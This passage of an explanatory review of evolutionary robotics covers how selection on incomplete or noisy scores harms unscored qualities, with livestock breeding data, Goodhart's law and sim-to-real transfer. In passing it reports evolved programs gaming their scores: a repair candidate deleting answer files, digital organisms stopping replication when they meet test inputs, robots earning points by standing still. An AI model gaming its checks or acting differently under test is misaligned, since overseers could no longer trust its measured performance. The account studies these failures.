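Haasdijk and colleagues then slowed down robots that collected both colours of puck. They multiplied each robot's speed by the share of its pucks that were the colour it had collected more of. A robot that collected only green pucks drove at full speed, one with three green pucks for every red one lost a quarter of its speed, and one that collected both equally lost half. Faster robots could gather more pucks and reach more eggs.

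Without the market, most populations collected almost exclusively one colour (green in some runs, red in others), and few collected roughly equal numbers of both. With the market, the populations still collected both colours in roughly equal amounts, and this time the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.000001). The robots that specialised scored well on the total collected, but they would have left the user with a swarm that barely did one of its two jobs.

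The loss occurred because the environment penalised versatility and the score did not reward it. When robots could have both abilities without penalty, selecting for a total score harmed neither.

Haasdijk and colleagues could make the speed penalty harsher by raising the share in their formula to a higher power. When the penalty was so harsh that individual robots had to specialise, most populations again settled on one colour, even with the market. The market had worked by keeping individual robots versatile, and it did not produce a stable mixture of green and red specialists. One possible reason is that an exchange rate can reward red pucks only if some genome in the egg has collected any. Once red collectors are rare, many eggs may never receive a genome from one.

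The market worked well even with badly chosen rewards. Haasdijk and colleagues made green pucks worth 10, 50 and 100 times as much as red ones. The populations shifted somewhat towards green but still spent considerable effort on red. The shift was small because the market's formula lowers the value of credits as they become more common. If each green puck earns 100 credits, green credits become 100 times as common, and their value relative to red credits falls by the same factor. Designers who use such a market may therefore need only a rough idea of how much each task is worth. However, collecting green pucks takes almost the same skill as collecting red ones, and the experiment did not test tasks that call for different kinds of behaviour.

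### Selecting for survival alone

The opposite mistake is to select for survival and expect other abilities to follow. The mEDEA robots picked up pucks only by accident, and when the pucks were poisonous, they learned to avoid them. After the rules changed in the food experiment, the robots gathered about as much energy as they used. Bredeche and Montanier were not surprised, because extra harvesting would have taken time away from meeting other robots. Those robots would have been of little use to someone who wanted a surplus.

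Bredeche and Montanier still recommend that designers first obtain a population that survives reliably and only then optimise it for a task, but they add that this remains to be demonstrated. Other researchers evolve agents without a task in order to study intelligent behaviour itself. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project in which populations of agents evolve in virtual environments with no stated objective. The team hopes to produce "virtual lab rats" for basic research.

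A survival score can also leave out ethics. In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) built a text adventure game to see how agents that try to survive treat others. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes each scene and offers four choices. A separate copy of the model determines which choices the player would survive and rates each choice from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love. In every scene, two choices score above 50 and two below.

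The first of the three agents that played was a neural network evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that mutates both a network's connections and their strengths. Its fitness depended only on how accurately it predicted which choices it would survive. The second was a similar network trained by stochastic variational inference (SVI), a non-evolutionary statistical method. The third was GPT-4o itself, given written lessons from its earlier games. Each agent played 500 scenes at each of three increasing levels of danger, with a round of learning after each level, and then 300 test scenes covering all three levels. The two networks received the ethics scores as part of their input, but no agent was rewarded for a high score.

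The agents' ethics scores did not fall as the danger rose, though they should have if fear for their survival had driven the agents to behave badly. The correlation between danger and ethics was 0.07 for the NEAT agent and 0.03 for the SVI agent, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4o it was 0.12, a slight tendency towards more ethical choices in more dangerous scenes that was only just significant (p = 0.049). Waldner and Miikkulainen write in their introduction that the SVI agent resorted to unethical behaviour when danger rose, but the correlation they report does not support this.

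The choices look more like indifference than cruelty. Half the choices on offer were low-scoring, so an agent that ignored ethics would pick one about half the time. In the test scenes, the NEAT agent made a choice classed as apathy, exploitation or cruelty 147 times out of 300, the SVI agent 158 times out of 300, and GPT-4o 129 times in the 279 choices reported for it, all close to half. Selection for survival had given the NEAT agent no visible preference for either cruelty or kindness.

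GPT-4o was also the best of the three at predicting what it would survive. Waldner and Miikkulainen suggest that its earlier training on large amounts of text explains its success. But it had another advantage: the same model had written the scenes and decided who survived. A player that shares the judge's assumptions will tend to do well even if it understands danger no better than the other players.

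The game was also a weak test of whether agents will give up ethics to stay alive, because they seldom had to choose between the two. At the middle level of danger, the choices that led to survival were more ethical on average than the fatal ones, with scores of about 52 and 42. At the highest level, where a conflict would have mattered most, the averages were nearly equal, at 50 and 49.4.

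## Why do qualities that are not scored decline?

Leaving a quality out of the score does not by itself make it worse. Under MONEE, for example, robots that learned to collect harmless pucks spread their genomes as well as robots without a task. A decline needs some other cause. One possibility is a trade-off, in which improving the scored quality uses up something the unscored one needs. Mutations may also damage the unscored quality while selection does not remove the damage. The highest-scoring candidate may owe part of its score to luck, and so be worse than its score suggests. Finally, a score that correlates with what the designer wants among ordinary candidates may stop doing so among extreme ones.

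### Trade-offs between traits

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait changes others. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) give two reasons in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. A single gene may affect several traits, or the genes for different traits may be so close together on a chromosome that animals inherit them together. The first reason can also apply to evolved controllers, since one connection in a small neural network can affect several behaviours.

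Breeders use the breeder's equation, Δz̄ = h²S, to predict how selection will change a single trait. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average over one generation, and S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the whole population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that is genetic. If h² is 0.5 and the parents average 2 units above the population, their offspring will average about 1 unit above it.

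The version for several traits, which *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out for plant breeding, is

Δz̄ = G × β.

- **Δz̄** is now a list of changes, one for the average of each trait.
- **G** is a square table of genetic variances and covariances. The entry G_ii is the variance of trait i, which measures how much individuals differ in it for inherited reasons. The entry G_ij is the covariance of traits i and j. It is negative if the genes that raise one tend to lower the other.
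- **β** is a list of selection gradients. The entry β_i is how steeply an individual's relative number of offspring rises with trait i when the other traits stay the same.

With only two traits, task performance (t) and survival (s), the equation becomes

change in task = G_tt β_t + G_ts β_s

change in survival = G_ts β_t + G_ss β_s.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is −0.5.

| Selection on task, β_t | Selection on survival, β_s | Change in task | Change in survival |
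|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |

When selection acts on the task alone, survival falls by 0.2 every generation, even though being worse at surviving gives no robot a direct advantage. Selecting for survival half as strongly as for the task stops the decline but reduces progress on the task by a quarter.

A designer who values the two traits equally would gain 0.2 in total per generation from the first policy and 0.3 from the second, so a decline in one quality doesn't always mean that the whole agent is getting worse. Under selection on the task alone, survival declines only if the covariance is negative. Survival would rise by 0.2 at a covariance of +0.5 and stay unchanged at zero.

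The equation is most reliable over a single generation. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, stress that the response to selection depends on genetic variation, and selection can use up that variation. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* adds that the formula relies on a normal distribution of genotypes. The genotypes in a population of 50 robots descended from a few champions may not be normally distributed.

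### What happened to farm animals

Livestock provide a large test of these ideas, because breeders have selected for production over many generations and have records of what else changed. Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on meat chickens, pigs and dairy cattle.

The effects are clearest in poultry, which breeders selected intensely and almost entirely for body weight. Dutch meat chickens put on 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 grams a day in 1996. Several studies compared heavy lines with other lines:

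- During an outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys selected for weight died, against 1.6% of a control line bred at random. When researchers exposed turkeys to Newcastle disease virus, the figures were 32.5% and 15.8%.
- Hens selected for high weight laid more eggs than hens selected for low weight, but 17.1% of the eggs were defective, against 2.4%.
- Newly hatched chicks from a low-weight line could take in far more food by force-feeding than they chose to eat. Chicks from the high-weight line could take in no more, because they were already eating all they could hold. Rauw and colleagues report the suggestion that selection had damaged the brain's control of appetite.

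In one comparison from the review, 9.7% of a commercial chicken strain from 1991 had died by 42 days of age, compared with 2.2% of a line from 1957. The two lines came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the damage is consistent with a trade-off over a shared resource. Fast-growing chickens need more oxygen, but their hearts and lungs are smaller relative to their bodies. Rauw and colleagues describe a shortage of oxygen as a likely cause of the heart failure that became common in these birds.

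Male turkeys eventually grew too heavy to mate naturally. This would have ended selection for weight in the wild, but breeders used artificial insemination and kept selecting for it. Similarly, a central computer can copy the best collectors even if they can no longer reach another robot.

The evidence from pigs and cows is mixed. In one experiment, 41.5% of boars selected for lean growth had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. In another, five generations of selection for growth had no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs. A 20-year experiment found that dairy cows selected for milk took 217 days to conceive again after calving, while unselected cows took 74, but the comparison included only 20 animals. In an experiment with 1,056 Jerseys the gap was 11 days, and one with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend over the years.

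It is hard to tell from farm records whether high milk yield itself lowers fertility, because farmers treat their best milkers differently. For example, they may deliberately breed a productive cow later, which makes her look less fertile. A later review, *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021), again found that selection for output harms health and welfare, often more so in intensive farming.

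Breeders have since begun to score traits they had left out. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service, they shifted their attention from milk yield towards health and fertility from about 2000. In the equation, this adds a second entry to β.

### Hens judged by the cage

A trait can also harm other individuals, and a score computed separately for each individual does not count that harm. Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact. He housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Craig and Muir (1996), who studied the same hens' behaviour, report that the criteria were survival and egg production. A hen that laid well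 but injured her sisters would therefore lower her family's chances of being kept.

| Hens in shared cages, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hen-days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

In the table, survival and production rose together. At the old laying rate, hens that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each, so more than half of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

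The experiment shows that breeders can quickly improve survival and production together. It provides weaker evidence about what had gone wrong before. Muir kept an unselected line for comparison, but housed those hens one to a cage, so the comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages by generation 6. He also had no line selected on each hen's own laying. Because the families were judged as groups and survival counted towards the result, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the improvement.

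### A theorem about incomplete scores

The breeder's equation covers one generation at a time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the long run, in which an optimiser raises an incomplete score as far as it can. They model a person instructing a robot, but their result does not depend on how the robot searches, so it also applies to selection if the model's assumptions are met.

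A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. They assume that:

- the person's utility U is continuous and rises when any attribute rises;
- the attributes share limited resources, so that a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the score is continuous, depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of them;
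- the optimiser moves gradually through possible states and eventually brings the score to its maximum, or raises it without limit.

The first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its lowest value. Suppose the state had settled while a robot still had some battery reserve, which the score ignored. Using a little of that reserve would free resources for something the score does count, such as ore collected. The score would rise, so it cannot have been at its maximum when the state settled.

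An attribute at its lowest value may still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the result is arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a compact set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the state either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete score will eventually bring utility below u, however low u is.

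The proof considers the possible states with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest score. From this state, the optimiser can raise the score further by making the same swap, lowering an omitted attribute and raising a scored one. Any state that scores higher than the best in the set must lie outside it, so its utility is below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the compactness condition fails, an optimiser can push at least one incomplete score to its limit without forcing utility down.

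In one published example, a website ranks content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. These values already reach the limit, so raising revenue and engagement together forces the other two down. Optimising the incomplete score helps at first, raising the total to 20 when all four values are 5. Continuing past that point does harm, lowering the total to about 14 when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the others drop to zero.

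The assumption about shared resources is the hardest to accept for robots. In the model, raising one attribute never makes another easier to raise. But a charged battery makes it easier for a robot to collect ore, and a robot with a flat battery collects none. The theorem fits better when trials are so short that the robot can run its battery down without losing any ore. Evolution also usually stops well short of the highest possible score.

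Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person revise the score at regular intervals. If there is no limit on how much the robot can waste, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by always scoring the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. Small enough steps then raise utility until too many attributes are equally valuable at the margin. Experimenters who patch a fitness function after each run do something similar, but they usually wait until something has gone wrong.

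### Decay through mutation

An ability can disappear even if keeping it has no disadvantage. A random change to a working controller is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Selection removes the damage if it reduces the number of offspring, but otherwise damaged genomes spread as easily as intact ones.

Suppose that in each generation 1% of offspring lose some ability and none regain it. Without selection, the share that still has the ability after t generations is 0.99^t, which is 37% after 100 generations and 5% after 300. If robots without the ability have 5% fewer offspring, the share without it levels off at a fifth of the population. In general, this share settles at u/s, where u is the rate of loss and s is the disadvantage, provided s is larger than u.

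Weak selection is therefore enough to preserve an ability that mutations rarely destroy. In the trade-off example, selection on survival had to be stronger, at half the strength of selection on the task. The rate of loss depends on the controller. Reil and Husbands changed about one number per genome in each generation. At that rate, if an ability depended on a tenth of the numbers, a mutation would change one of them about once every ten generations, although some of these mutations would be harmless.

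A population can lose an ability only if it already has it, and robots that start from random genomes mostly have nothing to lose. The risk is greater when the designer first rewards a simple skill and then changes the score to reward a harder one. If the harder skill uses the simple one, selection continues to preserve both. Otherwise, the population may slowly lose the simple skill.

To distinguish decay through mutation from a trade-off with the scored task, an experimenter could choose parents at random and leave the mutation rate unchanged. If the unscored ability declines as fast as it did under selection for the task, mutation is enough to explain the loss.

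### Selecting the lucky

A candidate's score is usually its true quality plus some error, caused for example by a run of easy starting positions. The candidate with the highest score is therefore likely to be both good and lucky.

Suppose a program tests 100 candidates once each, and each score is the candidate's true quality plus a measurement error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Only half of the variance in the scores comes from true quality, so the winner's expected true quality is half its score, or about 1.8. The rest is lucky measurement error, which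 will not recur in a new test.

The single-trait breeder's equation gives the same answer if the offspring are exact copies. The chosen parent is 3.5 above the average and heritability is 0.5, so the copies will average about 1.8 above it.

Selecting on a noisy score still helps in this example. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a true quality of about 2.7, which is higher than that of the winner among 100. Averaging four tests of each of the 100 candidates reduces the error, and the winner then scores about 2.8 with a true quality of about 2.2. A fresh test of the winner, like the one Montes-Gonzalez gave the e-pucks, gives an unbiased estimate of its quality but does not improve it. Some evolved language-model agents have ended up worse than their starting point, and luck in the scoring is one possible reason.

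Luck can favour unreliable candidates, although it doesn't damage unscored qualities by itself. Suppose 50 cautious robots and 50 reckless ones have the same average performance, but the reckless robots' results vary twice as much. If each robot gets one trial, the top score will almost always belong to a reckless one. Averaging over more trials brings the robots' scores closer together, but the reckless group keeps its advantage because its averages still vary twice as much. To breed reliable robots, the designer has to include reliability in the score, for example by counting each robot's worst trial.

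### When extreme scores mislead

More selection kept helping in the last example because very large errors were rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They distinguish a weak case, in which increasing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong case, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are relatively common.

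The bug in Q\*bert shows how scores can have a long tail, since one rare sequence of moves earned far more points than any ordinary difference in skill could. A large enough search will select a candidate that finds such an exploit, regardless of its other qualities.

Sometimes the relationship between a score and the quality it is meant to measure changes at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that picks basketball players by height alone. Within the usual range, taller people tend to be better at the game. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, Krcah's first score for jumping ranked bodies of similar height correctly but stopped doing so once very tall towers appeared.

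*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two ways a measure can become inaccurate. The measure may be a simplified formula that was accurate only over the range in which it was checked. Or the process behind the measurements may change, as when wind too strong for an instrument makes it read too low. In both cases, the measure works well for ordinary candidates, so they give little warning of the problem.

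The fault in the score need not be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. The best policy is then to stay at the stepping stone forever, because M/20 at every step adds up to more than an occasional M. The same could happen with the extra rewards that designers add to help evolution get started. If a robot is meant to switch on a lamp but earns a little at every step for being near it, the robot may do best by never switching it on.

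### How this relates to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the common name for the way measures break down once people optimise them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four forms:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. This is the luck of the 100 candidates, and no choice of measure can avoid it unless the measure is exact.
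- **Extremal.** Selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the tall towers.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who raises her pupils' grades does not teach them anything. When AI developers train a language model against a learned reward, longer answers may likewise earn more without being better, a possibility that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses.
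- **Adversarial.** Other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which may not be true, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Some cases from digital evolution are hard to classify as causal or adversarial. The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers looks causal, because it tampered with the measure. Ofria's organisms, which stopped replicating when they met the test inputs, look adversarial. But neither had a goal of its own, and copying and selection were enough to produce behaviour that resembles cheating.

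Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects has no separate category for trade-offs. Their closest case is a goal that depends on several factors, only some of which the measure reflects. They treat this as regressional if the missing factor behaves like the expected error, and as extremal if it does not. Neither description quite fits the two-trait example, in which task performance continues to track the designer's overall goal while survival steadily falls. Goodhart's law does not cover decay through mutation, because that can occur even when nobody is optimising anything.

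### When the harm does not follow

Selecting for one quality can improve another if the same genes help both. Piglets from fast-growing, lean stock tend to be heavier at birth, and heavier piglets are more likely to survive. A robot that drives smoothly to reach its target faster may also wear out its motors more slowly. In such cases the covariance in G is positive, and the second quality improves even though it isn't scored.

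Spare resources can also prevent a trade-off. Rauw and colleagues describe Goddard and Beilharz's theory that an animal divides a limited supply of food and body tissue among growth, reproduction, movement and defence against disease. Domestication freed some of this supply because farm animals no longer search for food or fight off predators. While spare resources remain, production can rise without diverting any from health. Once they run out, further selection for production first diverts resources from traits outside the breeding goal.

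The dairy records fit this account. Data from before 1970 show little or no link between high yield and poor fertility, while reports of a conflict between the two became more frequent after 1975, as yields rose. Farm management also changed over the period, so the timing is only suggestive. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* notes that better feeding can restore a cow's spare resources until they run short again.

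Slack also depends on where the animal lives. High-yielding Western cows cannot maintain both their output and their health in the tropics, where they face heat, disease and poorer feed. Similarly, a robot evolved with plenty of battery power might show no conflict between collecting and recharging until someone fits a smaller battery.

Weaker selection slows the decline of unscored qualities but usually does not prevent it. Halving the strength of selection, β, halves both the loss and the progress in each generation, so reaching the same final performance takes more generations and causes the same total loss. Weak selection may still limit the loss if pressure from the environment outweighs selection for the task, or if the designer stops early, while the gains still exceed the losses. Rauw and colleagues attributed the milder side effects in pigs and cattle partly to less intense selection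 over fewer generations, and they expected the problems to grow if breeders continued to select for production alone.

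## What makes evolved agents hold up when conditions change?

A controller that fails in 5% of the conditions it will meet can easily pass a test. Its chance of succeeding in all of ten randomly chosen conditions is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a hundred conditions, the chance is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An experimenter needs 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if the controller fails in only 1% of conditions.

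Evolution makes a rare weakness harder to catch because it compares many candidates. In a population of 100 controllers that each fail in 5% of conditions, about 60 will get a perfect score on ten random trials each, and selection can't favor a controller without the weakness over those 60. If the same ten conditions return every generation, the population can also adapt to those ten in particular. If each generation faces ten new random conditions instead, a lineage that keeps the weakness has a 0.6% chance of never failing over ten generations.

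Which agent counts as robust also depends on how the designer combines the trials. Let S(a, c) be the score of agent a in condition c, as before, and p(c) the probability of meeting that condition. Then

average-case score = Σ p(c) × S(a, c), summed over all conditions c

worst-case score = the lowest S(a, c) in any condition c.

Suppose a reckless robot scores 1 in 95% of conditions and 0 in the rest, while a cautious one scores 0.8 in all of them. The reckless robot has the higher average score (0.95 to 0.8), but the cautious one has the higher worst-case score (0.8 to 0). Selecting for the average makes sense if a failure only leaves one puck uncollected, but selecting for the worst case makes more sense if a failure wrecks the robot.

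Random trials estimate the average well, but they make the worst case look better than it is. The lowest score in ten trials can't be below the true minimum, and for the reckless robot it would be 1 instead of 0 about 60% of the time.

### Varying the conditions during evolution

Computing time is limited, so experimenters have to choose between testing each agent thoroughly and running more generations. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, measured this trade-off on a standard control problem, in which a motorised cart on a 4.8-metre track has to keep two hinged poles of different lengths upright. To make the problem harder, they tilted the track by up to 15 degrees, varied its friction, and started each trial with the cart and poles in a different state. A trial ended after 1,000 time steps, or sooner if a pole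 leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart left the track. An agent's score was the fraction of the 1,000 steps it lasted, averaged over its trials.

The experiment compared runs in which the trial conditions stayed the same throughout, changed every generation, or changed every 100 generations. Each run was limited to 50 million trials. With a population of 100, giving each agent 25 trials allowed about 20,000 generations, while giving each 200 trials allowed 2,500. Afterwards, the evolved agents faced 1,000 new conditions.

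| Trials per agent | Conditions never change | Change every generation | Change every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 130 | – |
| 25 | – | 710 | 760 |
| 50 | 646 | 699 | 745 |
| 200 | 659 | 617 | 679 |
| 300 | 626 | – | – |

The scores are out of 1,000. Each is an average over ten runs at whichever mutation rate and level of randomness in selection worked best. A dash marks a combination the experiment did not include.

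The best agents had 25 trials each and new conditions every 100 generations. Extra trials did not make up for conditions that never changed. The highest score under constant conditions was 659, well below the highest on either of the other two schedules. But with 200 trials each, agents whose conditions changed every generation scored lower than agents whose conditions never changed.

In a separate comparison, changing the conditions every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations gave statistically indistinguishable results, all better than changing them every generation or much less often.

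Milano and colleagues think that new conditions keep the population changing, and that 100 generations of stability give selection time to build on the changes. Agents on the 100-generation schedule did change more, in both their genes and their behaviour, and agents that changed more also performed better, with correlations of about 0.5. However, the measure of behavioural change counted every trial in which an agent succeeded and its ancestor had failed, so faster improvement would raise the measure whatever caused the improvement. Milano and colleagues also tested whether changing conditions help because a run eventually meets an easy set that speeds up evolution. They copied populations into 100 different environments and found that, early in a run, the populations improved by a similar amount in all of them, which is evidence against this explanation.

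This method takes little computation, since the best results came from few trials per agent, but the designer has to know what will vary and by how much. The 1,000 test conditions came from the same ranges as the conditions used in selection, so the scores do not measure how the agents would cope with a track tilted by 20 degrees.

### When more trials do not help

More trials per agent can even do harm. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) evolved controllers for five simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a "half-cheetah", a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They varied each robot's starting posture and added random noise to its motor commands.

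To find out how much this variation disturbed selection, they scored every population twice and compared the two rankings. Let IV be the average difference between a robot's two positions, as a fraction of the length of the ranking. Two random rankings have an IV of about 0.333, so the share of useful information in a ranking is roughly

(0.333 − IV) / 0.333.

This was only 25% for the hopper and 3% for the humanoid. Evolution still produced effective walking or hopping in every robot except the humanoid, which learned to walk in most runs once the researchers reduced the variation in its starting posture.

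They then gave each agent 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 trials and lengthened the runs in proportion, so that more trials did not mean fewer generations. More trials improved the hopper, the ant and the humanoid, made no significant difference to the half-cheetah, and made the two-legged walker worse.

Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that evaluating candidates over many trials favours mediocre but reliable strategies over ones that sometimes do very well. They also point out that a noisy score occasionally lets a poor candidate reproduce, which can help the population escape a local optimum. Their experiment does not separate these explanations. It used ten runs per setting and tested each finished agent in only ten episodes.

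Variation also helped some robots avoid a loophole. One of the score functions, designed for reinforcement learning, gave a point per time step for staying upright, and many robots earned about 1,000 points by standing still. Robots evolved with strong motor noise were less likely to do this, and they often did better even when run with little noise. In general, the evolutionary algorithm worked much better with motor noise than with varied starting postures. A robot can correct a disturbed movement as it moves, but a bad starting posture may make it fall before it can respond.

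The designer still has to choose what to vary and how strongly. The IV measure can help set the strength, because a high IV in a run that makes no progress suggests reducing the variation or adding trials. Computing it requires one extra evaluation of the population per generation.

### Agents that generalise without being asked to

Some evolved agents cope with conditions that played no part in their selection. Forbes, Todd and Beer (2025), in *The role of signal in saltatory pursuit of cryptic stationary targets*, evolved simulated foragers, each with a network of five neurons, to approach a motionless target and stop beside it. A forager could detect a target up to 29 units away. During evolution, the target always started 22 to 26 units away, in one of 24 evenly spaced directions in front of the forager.

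The task had four versions, with 100 runs of each. The target's signal was either steady or on only 30% of the time, and the forager could either sense it while moving or had to nearly stop first. The best forager succeeded in 86 runs when the signal was steady and it could sense while moving, but in only 37 when the signal was intermittent and it had to nearly stop.

Forbes and colleagues then started each successful forager from 5,400 positions, only 900 of which were within the range used in selection. They also used five headings for each position, at least two of which put the target behind the forager, where it had never been during evolution. The strategies mostly worked well outside the range used in selection.

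This is consistent with the pole-balancing results, in which agents needed changing conditions. A forager that starts near the edge of its range passes through shorter distances on its way to the target, so evolution had already tested it at many of the "new" distances, whereas a cart on a level track never experiences a tilted one.

The foragers with an intermittent signal regularly failed, even from some positions within the selection range. More varied starting positions might not have helped them much, since their main difficulty was a lack of information. The test covered only the 238 successful foragers from 400 runs, so it measured how well good solutions generalised, not how often evolution produces them.

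### From the simulator to the robot

Making the simulator more accurate can narrow the reality gap between simulation and the physical robot, but it takes a lot of work and slows the simulation down. Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a crude simulator is good enough if the designer randomly varies its inaccurate parts between trials, so that evolved controllers can't rely on them.

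The designer first lists the interactions between robot and world that the task requires, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a wall. Jakobi calls these the base set. Everything else in the simulator is there only because the program needs some value or other. The designer then varies both at random:

- **Features outside the base set** vary so widely that a controller that relies on them cannot score well in every trial.
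- **The base set** varies by about as much as the designer thinks the model may be wrong, so that controllers have to tolerate errors of that size.

The variation has to occur between trials, not just within them. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and others added extra noise to a simulator in every trial. Because the noise was always there, the controllers evolved to use it and failed on the real robot, where there was less noise.

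Jakobi tested the method on a small memory task. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn to that side when it reaches a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no T-junction. Instead, it moved the robot from the end of one straight corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall. This put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so sensors pointing at that part of the wall returned high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in others still. The simulator also varied the width of the corridors (13 to 23 cm), the length of the first corridor, the robot's starting angle and the response of the wheels and sensors.

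Good controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations. This took four hours on a workstation of the time and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi copied one typical controller to a real Khepera, and it made the correct turn in all 60 trials, including some in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. A controller with a 5% failure rate would still pass all 60 trials 4.6% of the time, so the result rules out a high failure rate for this controller but not a small one.

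The method saves computing time but demands much foresight. The designer has to list everything the task requires and spot the simulator's artefacts, which Jakobi admits can be subtle. For example, if a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13, the simulator must return them in some pattern, and a controller may come to rely on that pattern. Too much random variation can prevent any reliable controller from evolving. The controllers also cannot use helpful real-world features that the designer left out.

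Koos, Mouret and Doncieux relied less on foresight in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They suspected that the controllers that do best in simulation often do so by exploiting its errors, so that performance in simulation conflicts with performance on the robot. Instead of trying to list the errors, they used a few real tests to learn which behaviours the simulator predicts badly:

1. The program evolves controllers in simulation.
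2. Now and then it runs one of them on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour.
3. From these tests it builds a statistical model that predicts the difference for controllers that have not run on the robot.
4. Selection uses two scores, performance in simulation and predicted agreement with reality. It favours the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate equals or beats on both scores while beating them on at least one.

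With about ten tests on the physical robot, this approach produced good controllers that transferred well, both for e-puck navigation and for walking with a four-legged robot.

The designer does not need to know what is wrong with the simulator, but must choose the features the model uses to measure how similar two behaviours are. If a harmless gait and one that exploits a simulator error have similar values for those features, the model will not distinguish between them. The method also requires a working robot during evolution. Its real-world tests cover only the robot and surroundings as they were then, so they provide no evidence about performance on a different floor or with a worn motor.

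### Finding out what has broken

A robot's body can also change after evolution has finished. One response is to evolve a new controller on the damaged robot, but this takes many trials, which drain the battery and may cause more damage. In work by Mahdavi and Bentley, a physical robot needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to recover 72% of its original performance.

In 2004, Bongard and Lipson, in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, proposed moving most of these trials into a simulator that evolution keeps up to date. Their robot had four legs and eight motorised joints. After damage, the algorithm repeats these steps:

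1. Run the current controller on the damaged robot and record its sensor readings.
2. Evolve changes to the simulated robot, such as a missing leg or a weak motor, until its sensor readings match the recorded ones.
3. Evolve a new controller in the updated simulator and return to step 1.

At first they judged a simulated robot by comparing how far it and the damaged robot walked. This worked poorly for partial failures, because two robots with nearly the same fault soon move quite differently under the same controller. They then compared the sensor readings over only the first 20 time steps, before the movements had diverged, and the algorithm recovered from several faults it had failed on before. In one typical run, one of the robot's sensors had lost half its strength. The algorithm first diagnosed a jammed joint as well as a fault in that sensor, but after the second trial it identified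 the fault exactly.

Bongard and Lipson tested 13 situations ten times each. In most cases, four trials on the damaged robot were enough to restore it. Evolving controllers directly on a similar robot had taken 3,550 trials and restored 80% of its performance.

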